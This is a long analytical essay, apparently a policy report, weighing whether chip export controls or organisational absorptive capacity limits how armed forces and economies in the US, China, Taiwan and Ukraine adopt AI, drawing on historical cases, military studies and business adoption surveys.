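To test whether Russia failed with radio because it was poorer than Britain in most respects or because its officer corps was conservative, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which navies adopted in the same years. Submarines were new and disruptive but had few civilian uses, so they did not qualify as a general-purpose technology. If either were the reason, Russia should have failed with submarines too, but it did much better. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, its best classes matched the best foreign boats, and they fought effectively in the Black Sea.

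This comparison makes general backwardness a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out. A submarine fleet needs a few hundred skilled people, whereas an army's communications need many thousands. A country short of educated people of every kind could therefore man 18 submarines and still have too few to run its field telephones, even if its electrical industry were no weaker than its other industries. Submarines also depended on electricity to some extent, and Russia relied on Germany for submarine engines. Ding and Dafoe admit that one case can support only limited generalisation, that AI differs from earlier technologies, and that military competition has changed.

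The Russian case also gives some support to controls on hardware. Russian electrical companies bought critical parts abroad, including high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. When the war cut off those imports, Russian factories could not make replacements, even with help from the country's war industry committee. The "industrial base" in the hypothesis therefore covers both a supply of engineers and the ability to make or buy equipment, which for AI would presumably include chips.

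### Would software be faster?

One objection is that a new model can reach every computer in a ministry overnight, while electricity needed wires, power stations and rebuilt factories. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform spread within months, whereas the US Navy took roughly fifteen years to integrate radio fully into its operations after it became available in 1899.

Senior officers' resistance to radio, not wiring, held the Navy back. A captain at sea had always been his own master, and the officers saw radio as a threat to their authority because it allowed officials on land to give him orders. According to Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist whom Ding and Dafoe quote, it took the First World War, several acts of Congress and executive orders from President Wilson to make the Navy change.

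Electricity's long delay thus had at least two causes, and software removes only one of them, the need to rebuild factories. A military may still have to decide that a logistics program can overrule a colonel, and then train and promote officers who are comfortable with that. The quick uptake of GenAI.mil shows that the Pentagon has largely solved the problem of access, but the Navy spent most of its fifteen years on questions of authority.

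Ding heard a stronger version of the objection from people in the national security community, who expect AI systems to build better AI systems until one country suddenly has the equivalent of a hundred million programmers. In December 2024, he still thought that companies would need people to monitor and deploy these systems and would have to reorganise around them, but he did not think either side was definitively right. If models come to do this integration work themselves, the history of electricity will be a much poorer guide to AI.

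### Copying a fighter and copying a model

Andrea and Mauro Gilli describe a different obstacle in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that copying someone else's weapon has become far harder over the past 150 years. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

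Imitation saves time and money only under two conditions. First, the imitator must already have, or be able to build cheaply, the laboratories, factories and experience needed to understand and use a foreign design, which the Gillis call absorptive capacity. Soviet spies obtained details of how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Second, the inventor's know-how must reach the imitator. Much of it no longer spreads, because it exists in the habits of large teams who learned by trial and error.

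The Gillis contrast Germany, which quickly matched Britain's dreadnoughts before 1914, with China, which struggled for years to match the American F-22 fighter. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. This example is now somewhat dated, since *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower* (McCabe, 2026) describes several simultaneous revolutions in Chinese air and space power and much more capable weapons. But the Gillis also said that some countries might catch up with time and effort, so their argument is still a reason to expect a delay, though not a permanent lead.

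Other scholars expect AI to spread easily. Daniel Drezner, whom Ding and Dafoe cite, argues that general-purpose technologies tend to narrow the gap between strong and weak states because they have low fixed costs and private developers. Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, whom the Gillis cite, make a similar argument about computers and software, because imitators don't need huge factories or much capital.

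Both expectations could be right about different parts of an AI system. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and suitable chips gets the same abilities without the know-how that went into training, whereas someone with a stolen blueprint for a jet engine still has to build the engine. Advanced chips are much more like the jet engine, since making them takes rare machines and long experience. A finished military system is also hard to copy, because its model has to work with radars, aircraft and encrypted radios while an enemy tries to deceive it. The Gillis note that software already causes most of the delays in advanced weapons. On this reading, models are the easiest part of the chain to copy, and controls on chips would have the best chance of lasting.

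The Gillis disagree with Ding and Dafoe about how much civilian industry helps an army. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce could go from making cars to making an excellent aircraft engine within a year. The Gillis think such leaps are now nearly impossible, because modern weapons need skills and machines that no civilian company has. Ding and Dafoe think a strong civilian industry is what an army needs. If military AI is mostly adapted civilian AI, then China's commercial AI engineers are an important military asset, which controls would miss if they ignored civilian users. If it is mostly specialised software for battle, those engineers will help less, and controls on particular military buyers and laboratories make more sense. Horowitz left this question open in 2018. The answer probably differs between, say, a supply depot and an air-defence battery.

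### Growth and other dangers

In his Senate testimony, Ding said his argument was most relevant to economic competition and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. He thought it might be right to look first at who innovates when the concern is prestige, control of supply chains or military power. But he added, citing his work with Dafoe, that an army can field an advanced system long before it has spread that system through its branches and units.

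This concession matters because the official reasons for the chip controls are mostly about those other dangers, some of which a single skilled team could pose. An official worried about next year's cyberattacks can therefore accept everything Ding says about the industrial revolutions and still want to keep a particular model from a particular agency.

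## What limits the fielding of AI by armed forces?

The case for building controls around absorptive capacity starts from the claim that armed forces today differ in the AI they have fielded mostly because they differ in absorptive capacity. Armed forces now use enough AI for researchers to study this directly, without relying on earlier technologies such as radios and submarines. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists six things an American military AI project needs: a mission, data, computing infrastructure, technical talent, feedback from users and a budget. Chip controls directly affect only the computing infrastructure. But a project can fail for lack of any one of the six, so it matters which of them armed forces are short of.

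### The best-supplied military

The US military can buy almost any chip it wants, yet Steckler found that it struggles to spread AI through its units. He had served as an Army aviation officer, and he added interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He concentrated on autonomous drones, which are among the hardest AI systems to adopt, and sorted the obstacles into eight groups. Only a few of them have much to do with access to chips or models:

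| Obstacle | One of Steckler's examples | Does it involve access to chips or models? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Yes, both |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing helicopters with an unsuitable drone until 2025 | No |
| Bureaucracy | A programme meant to deliver thousands of drones delivered hundreds | No |
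| Politics | Google left Project Maven after its employees protested | Sometimes, when a developer objects to military uses |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Partly, but mostly cheap, older chips |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter took six years to get from first flight to clearance for operations | No |
| Integration | A warship's captain postponed an AI software update during fighting with the Houthis | No |
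| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | No |

Steckler took part in the helicopter programme. In Iraq in 2006, according to the commander of the brigade involved, teaming Apache helicopters with drones raised the share of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%. In 2014 the Army began putting a drone called the Shadow under the same command as its Apaches. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle, and the helicopter crews were too busy to manage it. Some units stopped using their Shadows when they deployed. The Army still kept the programme going for a decade, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persevering. The case is only indirect evidence about AI, because the Shadow had human operators and little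 that anyone would now call AI, but it shows that a rich army can own a technology for years and barely benefit from it.

In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years under its Replicator programme, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget line of its own and had to use the armed services' existing contracts, and one office managed the Switchblade's airframe while another managed its warhead. Steckler also blames America's weak drone industry.

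In Steckler's account, a small drone can carry only so much weight and battery, which limits the chip on board and therefore the model it can run. He expects large unmanned aircraft to have enough computing power for capable autonomy soon, but thinks small ones still need significant breakthroughs. American companies face this limit even though they can buy the best chips. A country that could get only less efficient chips would presumably face a tighter limit.

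The United States also restricts the use of Chinese parts in its weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that this makes a drone "literally 100 times more expensive" to build in America. This is one company's estimate, and high American wages explain some of the difference. Still, it suggests that losing a hardware supplier can badly slow fielding even in a country with plenty of engineers. But the missing parts are motors, batteries and simple chips, not the AI chips that Washington controls.

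Armed forces can lose access to models for political reasons. Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The American military's access to the best models therefore depends partly on the consent of a few companies.

Steckler's findings fit the absorptive-capacity argument well, but he studied the military least likely to report a shortage of AI chips. Such a study can show that good access to chips is not enough, but not how a military would fare without it. He also does not estimate how much delay or expense each obstacle causes, so the five rows marked "No" do not outweigh the other three just because there are more of them.

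The obstacles would also change in wartime. Steckler expects a total war with a country like China to quickly remove most political resistance, speed up purchasing, and weaken old habits. He expects component shortages to last much longer, because a country cannot build a battery industry quickly. Integrating new systems across a large force would also stay hard. Some obstacles that look most important in peacetime might therefore matter less in the war that export controls are partly meant to prepare for, while hardware would matter more.

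### Chinese complaints before the chip controls

China is the main target of the controls, and its military publishes little about its own performance, so researchers read what Chinese officers and engineers write for one another. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16.

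Many of the complaints were about data. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that China's military still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. The country had not fought a war for more than forty years, so it had little combat data for training models, and its exercises were less intense than real fighting. It was also hard to share data between different services and weapons.

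Other authors worried about communications. Drones and other sensors were producing more video than military networks could carry, and sending information from a single platform to a processing centre in real time was often "impossible". An enemy could jam the links to drones in the air, and underwater vehicles could hardly communicate over long distances. They also complained that the PLA lacked common technical standards, that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and that commanders would not trust a system whose reasoning they could not follow.

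Chips came up much less often. Some authors mentioned a lack of computing power for combining data from many sensors, and a few wanted China to make its own advanced semiconductors. The clearest complaint about access to foreign technology came from the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry association, who wrote that domestic sensors were well below the best foreign ones and that industry feared rivalry with the United States would make the leading technology impossible to obtain.

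The lack of attention to chips in these articles is weaker evidence than it seems that chips were not a constraint. Nearly all the articles appeared before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, when Chinese buyers could still order Nvidia's best products. In addition, Bresnick found the articles by searching for AI together with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "nuclear weapons". That search would probably have missed an article by a supply officer who needed more servers.

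The complaints are also a poor measure of how much each problem matters. Engineers write about the problems they work on, such as data links. An author who calls data scarce hasn't shown that twice as much data would put any more systems into service. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick counted recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. That is sensible, but it treats routine advice as evidence of a problem. He set aside complaints about the workforce and about how the PLA plans to fight, so his study may understate the problems of people and organisation. He also warns that even PLA authors may not know about the latest military systems, or may not be free to describe them.

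### Chinese military AI since then

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study for RAND, an American research organisation. It reviews more than 100 articles and news reports from January 2024 to July 2025, when the controls were in force. The academic articles came from 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish. Most of the research aimed to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

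PLA writers described three main problems: too little real-world data and algorithms that perform poorly without it, commanders who do not understand AI, and new weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. An instructor at an army college argued that success depends on users who ask the right questions and know what a model cannot do. Some researchers proposed standard AI courses for officers, and others suggested lending military staff to large civilian projects to practise working with AI.

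A shortage of chips is not among these three problems, although China had by then been under the controls for more than a year. This is only mild evidence that chips were not the PLA's main difficulty, because an officer might avoid admitting in print that American restrictions were working. Wang and colleagues note that Chinese news media may leave out inconvenient weaknesses and that sensitive subjects may appear only in restricted journals. They sometimes had only an abstract to read. Their sources also differ from Bresnick's, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether complaints about chips grew after 2022.

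The researchers found a difference between what the PLA discusses and what it reports using. Army, navy and air force units have all reported using AI to manage warehouses, and there are many accounts of AI in education and simulated training. The researchers found only concepts for using AI to speed up combat decisions or for groups of AI systems that coordinate. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that a single operator could control more than 200 drones in tests by a military university, but this does not show that the system has been fielded.

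Absorptive capacity could explain this difference. A warehouse has regular records, familiar procedures and no enemy trying to confuse the software, so AI is easier to integrate there than in a battle. But the difference could also come from secrecy, since Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much depth as military logistics. Or the models may not have been good enough. Wang and colleagues think existing AI is well suited to spotting and classifying targets, but that automating complex tactical decisions will probably require a large jump in its quality. They were judging the models of late 2025, and models have improved since. If they were right, the limits of frontier models were holding back the most ambitious military uses, and better organisation alone would not have made those uses possible.

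Purchasing documents are more informative than journals in one respect, because the military has to spend money on what it asks for. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, another CSET study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to potential suppliers in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help find and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves.

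Many of the PLA's requests were for integration work, including software to combine data from satellites, drones, ships and sonar, networks to pass information between different kinds of equipment, and tools to help commanders choose targets. These requests match the problems described in the journals fairly well. The PLA also asked for storage and computing power for ocean-monitoring projects and, in some requests, for American-designed chips or Chinese models trained on such chips.

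Most budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues took this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting widely and expected some projects to fail. A military that tries many cheap ideas and drops the bad ones may learn faster than one that spends a decade on the Shadow. But the requests do not show which projects worked or reached a unit. The study also leaves out classified purchases, and the public requests included no major weapons systems.

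Weak officers can slow an army's adoption of AI, but they can also make it want AI more. The PLA has long complained of officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions on their own. According to Probasco and colleagues, it wants AI decision-support systems partly to make up for this. An excellent model might therefore be worth more to such an army than to one with excellent officers. But an officer who can't assess a battle may not be able to tell when the software has assessed it wrongly, which is why PLA authors also want better training.

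### Taiwan

Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, but its armed forces have only begun to adopt AI. *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick, 2026) reviews the nearly 50 articles on AI that Taiwan's military journals and the defence ministry's think tank had published since 2023. Only about a third discussed problems, so the evidence on those problems comes from perhaps 16 articles.

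Analyses of Taiwan's armed forces describe six barriers to fielding AI: fragmented management of AI, weak digital infrastructure, poor data, cybersecurity, limited ties with private companies, and a shortage of skilled people. Each service could build systems that do not work with the others'. Units hold their data separately, and its quality varies. The military isolates its networks to keep out Chinese spies, which makes it hard to pool data or update software often. The forces have filled only about 80% of their positions, and many soldiers are already busy responding to Chinese activity around the island.

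Sometimes rules prevent armed forces from using AI. In February 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025), Taiwan's defence ministry prohibited personnel from putting military data into ChatGPT, DeepSeek or any other generative AI service. It also banned two Taiwanese systems, one of which a state weapons institute had designed for military affairs. The ministry imposed the bans because it feared leaks. Chao and Bresnick report that it has since set up an AI office and begun to encourage the armed services to adopt AI tools.

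Taiwan is good evidence that a country can have plenty of chips and still field little military AI. Even there, computing power can be scarce. Several of the articles said that the defence ministry had too little cloud storage and computing capacity, and Chao and Bresnick want it to fix this before it tries to integrate AI across the force. Foreign export controls probably didn't cause the shortage. The ministry has struggled to invest enough in basic digital equipment, and a special defence budget in May 2026 paid for American weapons while cutting domestic programmes for new technology.

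This makes it harder to say what counts as evidence for either side. A ministry may lack servers because it never budgeted for them, which is an organisational failure and belongs under absorptive capacity, or because a foreign government blocked the sale, in which case the export control is the cause. An officer waiting for computing time would make the same complaint in either case. Journal reviews that record "insufficient computing" therefore can't settle the argument unless they explain why the computing is missing.

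### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has had far less money than the United States and no chip industry like Taiwan's, but by 2025 it was using AI at the front on a large scale. Most of its drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers by watching live video. The AI on board typically only recognises vehicles, helps the drone navigate, or keeps it heading towards the target the pilot chose if jamming cuts the pilot's link near the end of the flight.

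A Ukrainian start-up called The Fourth Law sells guidance modules of this kind for about $300 per drone. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate from March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the strikes are still imprecise. At the midpoints of those ranges, getting 100 drones to their targets would take about 670 drones without AI and 130 with it. This gain came from small vision models that do a narrow task and didn't require the latest large language model.

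The chips are small too. Both Ukrainian and Russian drones have carried Nvidia's Jetson, a compact computer for robots and other machines that run AI on board. Russia gets its Jetsons through grey-market traders. US policy towards China focuses on data-centre chips, which are very different from these modules. Smugglers can hide a box of Jetsons much more easily than a rack of servers.

Much of the work was fitting the parts together and teaching people to use them. Engineers spend hours making each piece of software run on drones that may be handmade, 3D-printed or factory-built. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to approve unmanned systems. It has since cut that to as little as two weeks, and it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. One analyst told Steckler that at least 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot.

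Ukraine has fielded more AI than Taiwan despite having less access to chips, so the two countries come closest to the comparison that the absorptive-capacity argument needs. But Ukraine was fighting for survival. Its senior leaders at first resisted small video-guided drones because they looked primitive, and changed their minds when Russia gained an advantage with them. Taiwan might reorganise just as fast after an invasion, if it had time. The comparison therefore supports the view that organisation matters more than chips at this level of technology, but it does not show whether Ukraine fielded more AI because it was better at adopting new tools or because it was desperate.

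Ukraine has also begun to face limits that better organisation won't remove. Its drones still need human pilots because pilots outperform the available autonomous systems. The head of The Fourth Law said in January 2026 that people were overstating the progress of drone swarms. Ukraine runs its targeting and coordination software on Western cloud services, its own data centres and computers near the fighting. Steckler reports that this network is already under strain as the army adds more AI. Computing power may therefore become a bigger constraint as an army gets better at using AI.

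### Targets in Iran

The American campaign against Iran is the clearest recent case of a frontier model being used in combat. Staff selected targets with Palantir's Maven system. According to an official cited by Steckler, Maven's pace had risen from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 with Claude. Steckler does not identify the chips Maven runs on.

To separate Claude's contribution from that of the new workflow, researchers would need to give similar units the same data, staff and procedures, and vary only the model. None of the American, Chinese or Taiwanese studies does this. They list obstacles inside one country's forces or describe what those forces want to buy. It would be just as useful to give the same model to two units with unequal data and training.

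US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, an average of about 340 a day. If the official's figures count roughly the same kind of target, Maven could handle almost three times that many a day before Claude was added. In that case, aircraft, munitions, human approval or a lack of worthwhile targets would have limited the average day's strikes more than the software did.

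The averages may hide busy days on which planners needed the extra speed, and Claude may have let fewer people do the same work or helped planners choose targets better. Steckler credits the AI systems with significantly increasing the speed and scale of the strikes, but writes that they brought no strategic success.

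## What limits the spread of AI through the American and Chinese economies?

Economies offer a second test of whether absorptive capacity explains who uses AI, because businesses answer surveys about AI more freely than armies do. Unlike Chinese firms, American firms can rent or buy almost any AI chip on the market. Ding has long argued that Chinese firms are also slow to adopt business technology in general.

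### Ding's "diffusion deficit"

Ding thinks China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it, and in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) he calls this gap a diffusion deficit. To measure it for his Senate testimony, Ding took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, and sorted its indicators into two groups. The quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms counted as innovation. The strength of links between businesses and universities counted as diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rank within each group:

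| | Average rank on innovation | Average rank on diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

The United States and China ranked almost level on innovation, but China ranked 20 places lower on diffusion. By this method the United States also has a diffusion deficit, ranking 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, compared with 33 places for China. Averaging ranks is rather crude, because the result depends on which indicators the index includes.

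Ding's other figures also show China behind the United States. China came 83rd in a 2017 index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. This matters for AI because a firm that doesn't rent computing over the internet has to buy its own servers or go without. Ding also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, a deliberately low bar, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China.

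In his 2023 testimony he pointed to weak adoption of earlier information technology and a shortage of ordinary AI engineers. *China's AI Implementation Gap*, a later essay, adds regulation. Rules on where firms may store data made foreign cloud services hard to use, and large state-owned companies were wary of giving their data to any outside provider. Draft rules from April 2023 told developers to verify the truth of their training data, which is close to impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. Beijing later relaxed some of these rules. A Chinese ministry put the shortage of skilled people at 5 million. Part of that shortage may come from hardware, since many Chinese universities lacked the computing power and data to give students any practice in building AI.

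Ding gave The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, a simpler explanation, which is that firms in poorer countries have less to spend on software. He made exceptions for technologies the state can order and pay for, such as high-speed rail, and for cheap consumer products such as mobile payments, which spread through China very quickly. If money is the main obstacle, the deficit is weaker evidence about Chinese organisations than it seems, and it should shrink as AI gets cheaper.

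Nearly all these figures date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. They measure how well China absorbed computers and cloud computing, and Ding used them to predict how it would absorb AI.

### How many American businesses use AI?

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked whether the business used AI in "any of its business functions" in the previous two weeks. Between December and early May, 17% to 20% said they had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October the share had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

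Before November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a restaurant that wrote its adverts with a chatbot could truthfully have answered no. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) reports that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the new one by February 2026. Most of this increase probably comes from the change in wording. The form changed again on 19 October 2026 and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", which may confuse some respondents.

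The census also counts a two-person shop and a national bank as one business each. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), corrects for this by weighting firms by their number of employees. Last winter 18% of firms used AI, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Surveys of people give higher figures still, partly because some staff use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI.

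Most of this use is shallow. In the Census Bureau's working paper, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over three years.

Export controls on chips don't stop American businesses from using AI, so they cannot explain why three-quarters of those businesses report no use. This partly supports the argument for absorptive capacity, but some of those businesses may have good engineers and clean data and still find nothing in their work that AI does well enough. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where much of the work is text and numbers, 50% to 60% use AI. The smallest firms also don't quite fit the argument, since a sole trader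 can use a chatbot without a data department. Willison finds that 23.3% of firms with one to four employees use AI, a slightly higher share than among firms with five to nineteen.

AI use recently grew by about two-fifths in less than a year. Firms can hardly have improved their skills and routines that fast, so better and easier models probably explain some of the growth. But businesses had expected most of it. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper in which over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that forecasts for the first half of 2025 were also about right. If new models had led many firms to adopt AI without having planned to, the forecasts should have been clearly too low. That may have started to happen. In the surveys up to early May, at most 23% of firms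 expected to be using AI six months later, and the actual share had passed that by early October.

### China's "AI Plus" plan

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set China's AI adoption targets in August 2025. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart devices include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and robots. The target therefore doesn't count firms, and a factory worker's new phone could add to the total even if the factory's work doesn't change. Zhu and Zhang (2026) reported in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* for Chinese state television that shipments of AI phones, AI computers and similar devices in China passed 100 million in 2025, and that officials expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026.

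The rest of the plan seems to address the deficit Ding describes. It calls for AI teaching at every level of education, better datasets, affordable cloud computing, common standards and some tolerance for projects that fail. The government has since set up more than 30 "pilot bases", where companies can test AI applications at lower cost, and has pushed state-owned companies to open over 1,000 of their activities to AI projects. One base, in the eastern city of Jinan, is tackling factory software that is hard to upgrade, hard to use and poorly suited to industrial work, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026).

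An official of China's planning agency announced in July 2026 that AI's "overall penetration rate" in key industries had passed 80%, and Xinhua repeated the figure in December. Neither report defines the key industries or explains what a company must do to count. If one camera that checks for scratches is enough, the figure is quite believable but not very informative. Xinhua also quotes the economist Zhu Keli, who thinks AI is now spreading sector by sector but concedes that many earlier applications never got past the sample stage.

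The available figures count very different things:

| Where | Share | When | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.6% | Early October 2026 | A business used AI in any function in the past two weeks |
| United States | 32% | Winter 2025–26 | The same, with firms weighted by employees |
| United States | 41% | November 2025 | A person used generative AI for work |
| US, UK, Germany, Australia | 69% | Published early 2026 | An executive says the firm actively uses AI |
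| China | Over 80% | July and December 2026 | "Penetration" of key industries, undefined |
| China | Over 50% | Mid-2026 | A person uses generative AI |
| China | 70% (target) | 2027 | Smart devices and AI agents |

China's 80% and America's 24.6% aren't comparable enough to show that China is three times better at adopting AI. The figures for individuals are somewhat more comparable, but the American one covers only use at work.

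Use by individuals in China has grown fast. People's Daily Online (2026) reports that the country had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, more than double the figure a year earlier. By the middle of 2026 there were over 700 million, according to the People's Daily's *人工智能赋能千行百业（开局之年看规划落实进度条）* (2026). The same article describes a student intern at a glass company in Guangdong who used an office spreadsheet and some AI agents to build an automatic order system, solving a long-standing problem for the firm. This is a single story in a party newspaper, but if an intern can do a software engineer's job with ready-made tools, a shortage of AI specialists matters less than it used to.

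### What gets in the way

Chinese firms complain mostly that large models are hard to adapt to their needs. Ding's essay cites a report by Leiphone, a Chinese technology outlet, which found that many companies "do not really use large models". General models did badly on specialised industrial tasks, adapting them was expensive, and buyers had no good way to compare them. That was in 2023, and newer models probably do better on specialised tasks.

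In a more recent official survey of 200 manufacturers in Hefei, 44% had cut costs with AI, by an average of 7.1% (Wei 2026, *智赋制造 提质升级*). Hefei is home to the speech-recognition company iFlytek and spent over 2 billion yuan on AI support in five years, so this is close to a best case, yet more than half of the firms reported no savings. The survey was meant to identify the main obstacles, but Wei's article describes only progress. A companion article does describe obstacles in Wenzhou, a city of private manufacturers, where small businesses found AI costly, technically demanding and hard to deploy. The city responded with a public platform that offers over a hundred models and charges by use.

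Hefei's manufacturers reported more benefit from AI than the Western executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect on productivity. But the surveys asked different questions, and Chinese managers may overstate the benefits to a government surveyor.

These complaints do not include a lack of chips. This is weaker evidence against a chip shortage than it seems, because a small manufacturer buys AI as a service and would experience a shortage as high prices or slow replies. A firm might call AI "too expensive" because it lacks the skills to use it cheaply, or because its cloud provider is short of hardware.

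### Chips without customers

Since 2025 there have been reports of Chinese data centres standing partly empty. Working chips that nobody uses would be very direct evidence that hardware alone is not enough to spread AI through an economy.

The State Council's plan calls for better "supply-demand matching" of AI computing and for linking data centres together, which suggests that some capacity was not reaching the people who wanted it. *China's AI takes off* (2026), a brief from the National University of Singapore, warns of both "emerging overcapacity risks" and constraints on advanced chips. These problems can coexist because a country may have too few of the best chips in large, well-connected clusters and too many lesser ones scattered among local projects.

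It is uncertain how much capacity was idle in 2025, or how much is idle now. At least one new data centre seems to have filled quickly. According to the People's Daily, a centre in Wuxi, near Shanghai, opened in June 2026 with 2,000 Chinese-made AI processors and was full in less than three months, with more than 20 customers. But 2,000 processors is a small centre, and a party newspaper is unlikely to have chosen an empty one to report on. Over 62% of the work there was training, which means building or adapting models, and a full data centre doesn't by itself show that AI has spread to ordinary firms.

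An empty data centre would not show that local firms lacked absorptive capacity, either. Its owners may have built it in the wrong place, or to collect a subsidy. The chips may also be hard to use. In his April 2025 interview with Wang, Ding said that software was a bigger challenge for Huawei than customers' preference for Nvidia's chips, because developers were used to CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. If customers avoided a data centre because it had Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's, the export controls would be part of the reason it was empty. Idle capacity would then be a sign that the controls were hurting, which is nearly the opposite of how their critics would read it. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know which chips were idle, where they were, and what they cost to rent.

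### Is China still slow to adopt?

Ding still saw a deficit in April 2025. He told Wang that many Chinese companies did not use cloud computing, but said it was too early to judge how well China would adopt AI at scale.

Reported figures suggest that some of the weaknesses he described have since faded. By December 2025, 89.6% of major Chinese industrial firms had carried out some digital upgrade, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). This covers large manufacturers, whereas the worst of Ding's figures were about small firms, and an upgrade could be anything from a few sensors to a rebuilt production line. PwC's *Global AI Performance Study China Report* (2026) ranks Chinese enterprises first in the world for "AI fitness". PwC is a consultancy that advises such companies, and it uses its own measure of fitness, so its ranking deserves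 less weight than the official figures, even though those are vague.

Ding's exceptions may also cover more of AI than he expected. Chatbots have spread much as mobile payments did, and the Chinese state owns many of the hospitals, mines and power companies that could use AI. According to another article published alongside Wei's, a diagnostic assistant now runs in every public hospital and more than 500 village clinics in Jiaozhou, part of the city of Qingdao. In the United States, each private clinic would have to decide for itself whether to buy such an assistant.

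China's lag in adopting computers and cloud services was fairly well documented up to about 2020. The evidence doesn't establish whether China has a similar lag with AI in 2026. Chinese consumers and large manufacturers no longer look slow to adopt it, but small firms may well be, and official figures barely measure how deeply anyone uses AI. Asking a random sample of Chinese businesses the US Census Bureau's question about AI use would resolve much of the uncertainty. Until someone does, American officials can't safely assume that Chinese companies would leave extra chips idle.

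## Does the spread of AI itself depend on controlled chips?

An AI model needs chips every time somebody uses it, as well as for training, so a country that adopts AI widely needs more chips than one that does not. This weakens the argument, made by advocates of absorptive capacity, that taking chips away from a rival would barely change the AI it has in use. That assumption would be fairly safe if developers needed chips only to train models.

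### Why adoption uses up chips

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the chips do roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses. The amount of computation therefore grows with the size of the model and the number of tokens.

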